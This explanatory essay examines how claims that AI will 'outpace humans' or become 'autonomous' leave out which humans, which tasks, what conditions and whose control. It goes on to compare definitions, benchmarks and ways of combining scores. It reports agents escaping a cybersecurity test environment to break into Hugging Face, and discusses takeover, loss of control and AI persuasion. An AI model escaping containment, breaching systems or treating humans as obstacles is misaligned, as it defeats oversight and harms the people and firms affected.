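# What "outpacing humans" and "autonomous" mean in claims about AI risk

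## Common phrases about AI risk and what they leave unsaid

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often say that future systems will outpace, surpass or outsmart humans, and that they will be autonomous, meaning roughly that they will act without people directing them. Both claims are too incomplete to be true or false. "Outpace" compares two things, so the speaker has to say which humans AI will outpace, at which tasks and under what conditions. "Autonomous" relates a system to whoever might otherwise direct it, so the speaker also has to say whom the system will be independent of and what it will pursue.

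The claims that machines will outpace humans and that they will become autonomous are both about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machines began to think "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In another warning that year, quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing imagined a machine that surpasses people without being autonomous. It thinks "more intelligently than we do", but people keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

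Recent warnings vary considerably in wording. In October 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that the most advanced systems "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). On 3 September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders said that AI companies' leaders admit the technology "is escaping their control". The same month, the physicist Max Tegmark said that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted". CBS News quotes both in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

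On 10 November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said in Toronto that if the trend since 2018 continued, billions of AI systems could exist in four years, each better than the best humans at everything, much faster at thinking and relentless in pursuing its goals. "Everything" is BetaKit's paraphrase, in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The summary in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) has "almost everything", a weaker claim. A day later, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said "this stuff's going to get smarter than us", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models will be "clearly superhuman at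 improving themselves", according to The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'*.

Speakers can appear to contradict each other when they are making different claims. In the same CBS News article that quotes Tegmark, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". She was describing AI's current general abilities, while he was talking about how soon something will happen. Both could be right if progress is fast enough. They may well disagree about how fast progress will be, but the two quotations don't establish that.

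### The basic terms

A model is a trained program that takes in text or other data and produces output. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task or test.

The words "model" and "agent" are easy to confuse. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano described this as "The models hacked Hugging Face". Strictly speaking, agents hacked it, since a model with no tools can't reach anyone's network.

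A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Christiano cited one from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which consists of roughly ten-hour jobs of the kind clients give to freelancers. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports him as saying that AI systems did under 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do around 40%. That is a large increase, but it was measured only on those jobs.

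Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at about human level on most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which humans and which tasks. OpenAI's Charter counts only "economically valuable work", while IBM describes a machine with "a self-aware consciousness". Vallor quotes both in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a system that far exceeds human performance on almost all cognitive tasks.

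The step between AGI and ASI may be smaller than the names suggest. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, points out that a machine will be better at some mental skills than at others. By the time its weakest skill reaches human level, many of the others will be far above it.

### Where the definitions come from

Most definitions of superintelligence derive from two authors, one of whom is the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dated to 1965, introduced the "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". He concluded that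 the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The technology site Gizmodo has noted that discussions of AI rarely leave this argument out. The proviso about docility shows that Good treated control as a separate question from ability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the modern term "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open whether such an intellect would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation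 with the scientific community. The definition in his 2014 book, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, does not mention the best human brains.

The wording that now reaches most readers comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched it on 22 October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The definition of superintelligence appears in a paragraph of context above the call, not in the call itself, and the institute's announcement words it differently.

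| Definition | Compared with | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | any man, however clever | all intellectual activities | far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | much smarter |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, in AISafety.info | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
| Future of Life Institute, statement | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly |
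| Hardin, announcement | all humans | most cognitive tasks | no margin given |

The last two rows define superintelligence differently. A system that beat everyone at three-quarters of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would qualify under the announcement but not under the statement. News reports used even looser wording. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) uses "vastly more capable than humans", and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) uses "capable of outsmarting humans", which arguably applies to a chess program.

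All five definitions are about performance, and none mentions autonomy or the system's goals. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. He may be right that people couldn't understand or control it, but he was mistaken that this follows from the definition, so the claim needs a separate argument.

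### The argument in three premises

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. AI will exceed human capability.
2. It will act without human control.
3. Its ends will conflict with ours.

These premises supposedly imply that people will lose control of their future or even their lives. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on AI ethics, the philosopher Wheeler describes the feared machine as a superintelligence "whose self-generated goals and interests diverge radically from our own". Hinton keeps the first premise separate from the third because "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things".

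Each premise leaves something out. The first doesn't specify which humans AI is being compared with. As the table shows, "human capability" might mean that of a typical adult, of the best specialist in each field, or of everyone together. Tegmark told CBS News that an AI or cluster of AIs "smarter than all of humanity together" would certainly count as superintelligence, but he did not say that AI had to be that capable to qualify.

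The second premise has to specify whose control the system is free of. Sanders was thinking of companies losing control of their own products. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a different danger in the same article: if the companies do succeed in controlling superintelligence, the machines will be "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". Those machines would be under human control, but not the control of the public or, perhaps, of any government.

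The word "ours" in the third premise is a problem because Kokotajlo's handful of people have human ends that the rest of humanity may not share. The premise also doesn't specify which of the system's ends it means. Christiano fears that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle". An agent can do that while pursuing a high test score, without hostility or a wish to rule, so a conflict over means may be enough.

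The word "takeover" in the conclusion also needs defining. Christiano uses it to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, so that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US army. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. In November he called the risk of takeover within three years "high". It's hard to tell whether his estimate had risen, because the two events may not be the same and "high" is not a number. He adds that any figure for these risks expresses a subjective opinion. Even if every missing detail is filled in, the argument works only if its words keep the same meaning throughout.

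### Ambiguous words and vague ones

A word that fills a gap can itself be ambiguous or vague. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. A vague word, such as "tall", has no sharp boundary to its meaning. Some words in the AI risk debate are both ambiguous and vague.

AI Impacts's discussion of "human-level" illustrates both ambiguity and vagueness. The phrase is ambiguous because it sometimes means that a machine can reproduce what a person does at any cost and speed, and sometimes that it can replace the person, which requires it to be about as cheap. A machine that costs ten billion dollars a year to run could be human-level only in the first sense. The phrase is also vague. If machines replaced every hairdresser and gave slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts, it would be unclear whether that was human-level hairdressing, and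 AI Impacts asks where the line would go.

Ambiguous and vague words need different remedies. If a word is ambiguous, the speaker has to choose one meaning and keep to it, or use two words. If it is vague, the speaker has to draw a line, knowing that it is partly arbitrary, or report the measurement instead. Mixing up the remedies wastes effort, because being more precise about haircuts, for example, won't settle whether cost counts.

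Claims that use "autonomous" need to specify both the sense and the degree. Wheeler separates a demanding sense, in which a machine arrives at its own goals, from a milder one, in which people hand over much of the control within some domain, as they do to self-driving cars and some weapons. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A car maker and a philosopher may therefore both call a machine autonomous without sharing any belief about it, and two philosophers who agree on the sense may still disagree about how much autonomy a machine needs to qualify.

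"Superhuman" has the same two problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the term less vague in *Superintelligent* by dividing performance into grades. A "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, while a "strongly superhuman" system beats all humans by a significant margin. Above that is "optimal" play, which nothing can improve on. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence can do no better than a careful child. "Significant" is still vague, but the grades separate beating most people from beating everyone.

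Grades don't resolve the ambiguity that most concerns the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor calls this vague and asks what a task is. Her deeper complaint is that "superhuman" ordinarily means human and more so, which she thinks can't describe a machine without consciousness or empathy, however many tasks it does better than people. This is a reasonable point about the word, but it does less to weaken the warnings, since a system could break into a power grid without feeling anything. Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable systems in critical infrastructure are dangerous.

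### The blanks in one sentence

The claim "AI will soon outpace humans and run itself" leaves eight details unspecified. Two of them are the date meant by "soon" and the system meant by "AI", which could be one agent or a billion copies.

- Which humans? Bengio's "most individuals" is a much lower bar than Christiano's "best humans", and all of humanity working together is a higher one again.
- Which tasks? Wang's warning followed a claim of 20 November 2026 that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians had checked the proof by computer, and ordinary human review was still to come, as Sakal's *सुपरइंटेलिजंट AI लवकरच येणार; तयारीसाठी माणसाकडे एकच वर्ष!* reports. Wang reasoned from there to nearly every field, on the ground that most fields set easier problems. That is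 an inference about other tasks, and it needs evidence from them.
- Under which conditions? The blank covers time, money, equipment and how often the system may fail.
- Level or pace? "Outpace" can mean being better, working faster or improving faster. Wang also spoke of progress "beyond what humans can understand or monitor", which is a claim about speed and says little about who would win at any given task.
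- Independent of whom? A system may need no one to approve its steps and still depend on a company to pay for its electricity.
- Pursuing what? It may be a job that a user assigned, a score that training taught the system to seek, or a goal that it somehow came to have for itself.

"Outpacing humans" and "autonomous" can make very different claims depending on the details left unstated. They could mean that an agent finishes a ten-hour freelance job sooner than the freelancer would, with nobody approving its steps. They could also mean that AI systems outperform all of humanity combined at every cognitive task, keep themselves running without help, and do so in pursuit of goals that no person gave them. Researchers could test the first claim this month by timing a few hundred jobs, but a positive result would be very weak evidence for the second.

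## Choosing which humans to compare the system with

A comparison group is the people a system is measured against, together with their tools and organisation. The usual choices range from the median adult to professionals, top experts, teams and humanity as a whole. A system can be well above one of these groups and well below the next, so whether "AI has surpassed humans" is true depends on which group is meant. The right group depends on the worry, so it should be accountants if the worry is that accountants will lose their jobs, and a government if the worry is that a government couldn't stop a dangerous system.

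### Ordinary adults and professionals

The median adult is the lowest standard in common use. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a slightly higher standard, a "well-educated adult". These comparisons suit claims about generality, because ordinary people can do a huge range of things tolerably well. But the comparisons are little use for judging skilled work. Most adults can't read an X-ray, so a system could read X-rays better than the median adult and still be useless to a hospital.

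For claims about job loss, the median professional is a better choice, since an employer considering replacing a worker compares the system with somebody who can do the job. The match is still rough, because a cheap enough machine, like the machine hairdresser in AI Impacts's example, might replace people before it performs as well as the median professional.

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned the professional standard into a scale with five levels above a Level 0 for software that isn't AI. The examples are narrow systems, which reach their level at one kind of task.

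| Level | Threshold | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | the chess program Stockfish |

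A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and a general system at Level 5 is a superintelligence. The percentiles are based only on adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a tester rating a system's written English would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

Percentiles can hide how many people are still ahead. If a million people practise a skill, a system at the 99th percentile is worse than 10,000 of them, and those 10,000 may well do most of the original work. Level 4 could therefore be too low a threshold for scientific discovery while being far higher than job loss requires. Morris and colleagues match Level 4 to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. They also say that Level 2 may bring rapid social change, and Level 2 seems the more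 relevant threshold for employment. A system would threaten accountants' jobs once it was better than half of all working accountants, long before it was better than 99% of them.

In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with Morris and colleagues' Level 2, but the two definitions use different comparison groups. The report uses the median person alive today, while Level 2 includes only people who have the relevant skill. The difference is large for a skill like reading X-rays, which the median radiologist does very well and most people can't do. Anyone who cites the DeepMind definition should say which group they mean.

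### The best individual

Comparison with the best individual suits claims about scientific discovery, where a result usually counts only if nobody has reached it before. But "the best humans" could mean one outstanding person or a different person for each task, and no one is both the world's best surgeon and its best topologist. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online book *Keep the Future Human*, points out that many definitions of AGI now require a kind of intelligence that no single human has and only a large collection of top experts would have. A system that equalled the best specialist in every field would be more capable overall than any person who has ever lived. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence even if it never exceeded that level, though they reserve the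 term for something stronger.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, defines superintelligence by its distance above the best individuals. Its summary has "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The full definition replaces "much better" with a unit, the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The gap between an ASI and the best humans has to be "2x greater" than that. The phrase could be read as three times the size, but the formula in the notes makes it twice:

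s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

Here s is the number of standard deviations above the median, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a group is spread. The median professional is at zero, so an ASI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. Suppose the best person in some field is four standard deviations above the median, which is about one in 30,000 on a normal curve. The ASI would then be twelve above, a level that fewer than one person in 10³² would reach on the same curve. No real population is that large, so the forecasters imagine drawing people from parallel Earths.

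"Median professional" also has a special sense here. It means the skill the median professional would have if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. The forecasters make this adjustment because professions differ in size and competence. Without it, a profession that admitted only brilliant people would have a small gap between its best and its median, so a system could count as superintelligent at that job with a small lead.

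A definition with a unit is more useful than the phrase "much better", since two people can at least discover that they disagree about the number. It would still be very hard to apply, because nobody knows whether ability follows a normal curve so far beyond the human range. The notes also narrow the tasks from virtually all cognitive tasks to 95% of the jobs that people in the US do remotely, and they allow three months' preparation with the resources of a large technology company.

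### Persuasion: a test against named experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with humans of several skill levels at persuasion alone. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

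| Human persuaders | Humans' effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people from a sample representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The canvassers did about as well as the best amateurs, although they had held a median of roughly 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Practising a skill for a living evidently doesn't guarantee being better at it than the best amateurs, which is a good reason to specify who the humans were and not just call them experts.

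The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for a second round after coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Measured within each round, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The researchers also looked for individuals who might have beaten the AI even though their group lost, but found none. The highest estimate for any debater was 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for the AI.

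In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This is strong evidence about individual experts who type to strangers. It doesn't cover teams. It also doesn't cover people with AI tools of their own, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep machine-written text out of the human side. Leaving out these groups matters because the AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.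 A campaign office with a research staff and a stock of prepared answers might do much better than one champion typing alone. Hackenburg and colleagues add that salespeople, negotiators, politicians or someone the listener already trusts might also do better.

The effects also faded. In the first three experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation. The humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but anyone using these results to predict who would win an election has to account for the decay.

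### Pools of people

Some benchmarks report a human score that combines many people's results rather than measuring any one person. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles on coloured grids, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who succeeded in 62% of their attempts. The paper also gives averages of 66% and 75%, depending on how the attempts are grouped. Yet the final set contains only puzzles that at least two people solved.

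Suppose a model scores 95%. It beats the average person by 20 to 33 points, but it fails five puzzles in a hundred, each of which at least two people solved. A newspaper could report that AI had overtaken humans at these puzzles, or that it still couldn't match them, and both reports would be consistent with the score.

Something similar happened with the older version of the test, ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored up to 88%, which Chollet and colleagues describe as passing the "nominal human baseline" for the first time. Two people who had earlier tried another set of the benchmark's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The model's score was above a typical person's but below both of theirs.

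The pool's 100% on ARC-AGI-2 is partly a result of selection, since the designers discarded puzzles that fewer than two people could solve. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 analogy puzzles, kept such puzzles. Its average participant scored 69%, while two or more people solved 96% of the puzzles, a result that selection did not guarantee. A pool also benefits from whatever its best-informed member happens to know. One *ARCANA* puzzle drew on Kepler's second law, about how planets move, and only one of the six people who attempted it knew the law and solved it.

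The share of tasks that count as "solvable by humans" also depends on how many people try each one. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle to about ten people recruited online, and for 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of them found the solution. The paper predicts that this share would rise if a thousand people tried each puzzle.

A pool also differs from a team. Its members never meet, and the researcher uses an answer key to give the pool credit if enough of them were right. Members of a team have to work out for themselves which of them is right, but they can divide up a job that would take any one of them a lifetime.

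### A research field or a large firm

For claims about transforming science or industry, the natural comparison is with the kind of organisation that does such work now. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence at this level. They tie the idea loosely to the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of performance averaged over all computable tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. It must also be about ten times faster or better, and it must meet this standard on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. With 20,000 experts, for example, the humans would put in 200,000 working years, and the system would have to produce a better result within about one calendar year.

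The DeepMind report compares ASI with a large group drawn from all of humanity because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies running at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a collective. Setting the bar this high avoids the problem. The human result is the best that the group could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". This also deals with Bostrom's reason for excluding companies, that groups do many things worse than one person. If a committee would play chess worse than its strongest member, the system is compared with the strongest member.

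The year is fixed because people can do more with better technology, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. Without a fixed year, humans could meet any challenge by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. No system could then outperform humans, so nothing would count as superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology is not long enough to build an ASI.

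Fixing the year gives a stable measure of how far machines have come, but it doesn't show how a system would fare against the people it will actually meet. A system might easily beat the science of 2010 but have much more trouble with a present-day laboratory whose staff use AI all day.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of humans. This definition could be much harder to meet, because people may keep improving a powerful system's results long after it can beat them on its own. In chess, programs were beating the best players by about 2006, but teams of humans and computers started losing to computers alone only around 2016.

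The report rejects this definition because it encourages the mistake of thinking that humans would be obsolete. Even if humans could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile. This is a fair objection to the name, but a weaker one to the test itself, which concerns only whether human help improves the output. The rejected definition is arguably more useful for someone who wants to know whether human researchers will still have anything to contribute.

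### Humanity, and the objection that intelligence is collective

In a contest for power, the comparison group is whoever would resist. That might be an army or an alliance of states, with all the tools they have at the time, including other AI systems. Beating every person one at a time wouldn't show that a system could beat a government. A system also wouldn't need to surpass humanity as a whole to do serious harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face only had to get past one company's defences. Humanity has never acted as a single opponent, and real people are often less coordinated than DeepMind's "well-coordinated" experts, so a system might win even if it couldn't beat a united humanity.

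A more basic objection is that the comparison itself is a mistake. A February 2026 article in The Conversation argues that human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective". Scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and a language that took thousands of years to develop, and groups can outperform even their most capable members. Tests that compare a machine with one person on an essay or an exam therefore miss most of human intelligence. The article concludes that the idea of AI surpassing human intelligence "remains more hype than insight".

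Because human intelligence is collective, beating individuals at exams doesn't show that a system can match a scientific community. People who make this common inference need more evidence. But the comparison group can include the community, along with its libraries, instruments and division of labour, as DeepMind's does. Whether AI could surpass that group is a factual question, and the observation that human intelligence is collective doesn't answer it.

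The article also claims that AI systems work in isolation and do not cooperate. Genewein and colleagues give reasons to expect that future systems will cooperate. Copies of a program can share what they have learned directly, while humans have to compress it into speech and writing. If the comparison lets humans work with colleagues, it should also let AI systems work together.

The comparison also depends on which tools the humans may use. People have always used tools to help them think, so excluding tools would be arbitrary, but AI is now one of them. If the humans may use the system being tested, they can hardly do worse than the system alone, unless they use it badly. Anyone making a claim about humans with tools should therefore specify which tools, and from what year.

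### What a human baseline needs

A human baseline measures how well a comparison group does on the tasks given to a system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a large sample of people under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That is a sensible choice for claims about ordinary adults, but a claim about virologists requires a sample of virologists.

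*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, says a report should give the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also describe the participants' resources and any differences between the human test and the AI's. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer some other point of reference.

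By the same standard, a comparison needs justification when the human figure is neither an average nor the same kind of statistic as the model's. In the ARC-AGI-2 example, one model's single score and the pooled successes of several people measure different things. A fairer comparison would pool the results of several models, or of several attempts by one model, and credit any puzzle solved by at least two models or in at least two attempts.

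Effort can distort a baseline too, because bored participants who click through a test are likely to score lower, which makes a model look better. Chollet and colleagues note that earlier studies of their puzzles differed in participants, motivation, time limits and interface, which made the results hard to compare. For their own study, they brought people into a conference room, paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and added $5 for each correct task.

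Baselines become harder to obtain as the comparison group grows. Researchers can recruit 400 puzzle-solvers or 56 elite debaters, but hiring 20,000 experts for ten years and confining them to the technology of 2010 is impractical. The best available substitute is a problem that a field has already spent years on. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, as a recent feat of AI. Such a result may show that a system outdid a field on one problem, but their definition of superintelligence covers virtually all of them.

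## Choosing the tasks and combining the results

"AI outpaces humans" is usually a claim about many tasks. To judge it, people need a set of tasks on which to compare the system with humans (the task set) and a way to combine the results into one verdict (the aggregation rule). Changing either can reverse the verdict, even if the score on every task stays the same.

### "Most", "virtually all" and "all"

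"Most" tasks means more than half and "all" means every one, but "virtually all" has no agreed number. On a list of 1,000 tasks, a system must beat humans at 501 for "most" and 1,000 for "all". The AI Futures Project's figure of 95% would put "virtually all" at 950, though someone else could reasonably say 990.

"All" is often stricter than the speaker intends, because one trivial exception makes the claim false. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a few diners insist on being served by a human, machines can't replace every waiter, but this would hardly matter to the economy. The 2016 and 2022 expert surveys on AI progress asked about machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", but told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. This exception is sensible, although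 people will disagree about whether it also covers priests and therapists.

The share of tasks a system can do also depends on how people count them, since "writing a report" could be one task or fifty. Suppose a system can do nine of a job's ten tasks, but the tenth takes up half the working day. The system can do 90% of the tasks but only 50% of the work, measured in hours. Anyone who says "most tasks" should therefore say whether they are counting tasks, hours or wages.

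### Which tasks count

Paid work is the natural set of tasks for claims about jobs, but it excludes raising children. It also excludes plotting a coup, which matters more to some people who worry about AI. Money is a poor measure of how general a system is. According to *A Definition of AGI*, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting an AI as AGI if it can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that the iPhone generates billions of dollars but isn't generally intelligent.

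Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence use cognitive tasks instead, but it isn't obvious which tasks are cognitive. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out movement and touch because it aims to measure the mind, not the body. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that grasping something with five fingers and making sense of a cluttered room also take intelligence. A system could outperform every human at the usual cognitive tasks and still be unable to clear a table.

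Genewein and colleagues use cognitive tasks for AGI and a wider set for superintelligence, "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". The wider set includes games, art and politics, whether or not anyone pays for them. Human interests change, however, so a system that meets the standard today might not meet it in 2050. The widest set in use is all computable tasks, meaning every task that a computer program could set and score. This set doesn't favour what humans are good at, but nearly all of its tasks interest no one.

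The task set can also change how AI systems rank against each other. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues built a test of abstraction and prediction that isn't based on what an intelligent human would be expected to do. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil discussed the finding that newer versions of some models did worse on it than their predecessors. He thinks this is because developers have been tuning their models to human-centred tests. That is only one possible explanation of one team's results, but the results are a good reason to ask which tasks someone has in mind when they call a new model smarter.

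A claim about danger may depend on only a few tasks. *A Definition of AGI* describes a "pandemic AI" that could engineer and produce new pathogens and a "cyberwarfare AI" that could attack power grids, and says that such systems could arrive before AGI. Either could be dangerous even if it were worse than humans at most tasks.

### Three rules applied to the same scores

Suppose researchers test an AI and a group of humans on three families of tasks, with these results out of 100:

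| Task family | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 70 |
| Coding | 90 | 70 |
| Managing a project | 40 | 80 |

One rule is that a system must win on every task. Neither side does, so under this rule neither has surpassed the other. Another rule is that a system must win on a stated share of tasks. The AI wins in two of the three task families, which is enough for "most" but not for "virtually all".

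The other common rule is to compare weighted averages. If each family counts equally, the AI leads by 75 to 73.3. If project management counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the humans lead by 75 to 66.25. With mathematics and coding weighted equally, the humans lead whenever project management counts for more than 36% of the total. Its share under equal weights is 33%, so a small change in the weights can reverse the result.

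Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how the tasks are divided up. If the researchers split project management into "planning" and "supervising", with the same scores on both, there are now four families. Giving each a quarter of the weight has the same effect as giving project management half, so the humans win even though nobody's performance has changed.

Averages also let a strength make up for a weakness. This is reasonable when a firm can assign the AI to mathematics and a person to management, since it doesn't need one worker who can do both. But an average can mislead if the AI has to run a project alone, because great skill at mathematics won't help much if the AI fails to order the parts.

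Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, a preprint from the company ulam.ai, addresses this with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, the geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. In the example, the humans score higher even with equal weights, at about 73.2 to the AI's 69.9 or so. A zero on any task reduces the whole score to zero. That is too harsh for a system that can get help with the task it does badly, but it makes sense if one failure would ruin the result.

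The right rule for combining results depends on the claim. The claim that humans will have nothing left to contribute requires AI to outperform them on every task, or close to it. If the claim is that AI can take over most of the work in an office, a share of the work is enough.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, for example, averages a system's scores on ten abilities, each weighted at 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on patterns in people's test scores.

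| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

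These are scores for two particular models, so 57% shouldn't be quoted as the state of AI today. The breakdown is more informative than the total, because GPT-5 got nearly full marks for knowledge, writing and mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories.

The paper weights abilities equally to reward breadth, and says other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5's score of "57% of the way to AGI" therefore depends on the choice of weights as well as on its measured performance. If storing and retrieving long-term memories counted as one ability instead of two, GPT-5 would score 61%. If storage counted double, it would score 52%. An employer who cared only about knowledge, writing and mathematics could give it 97%.

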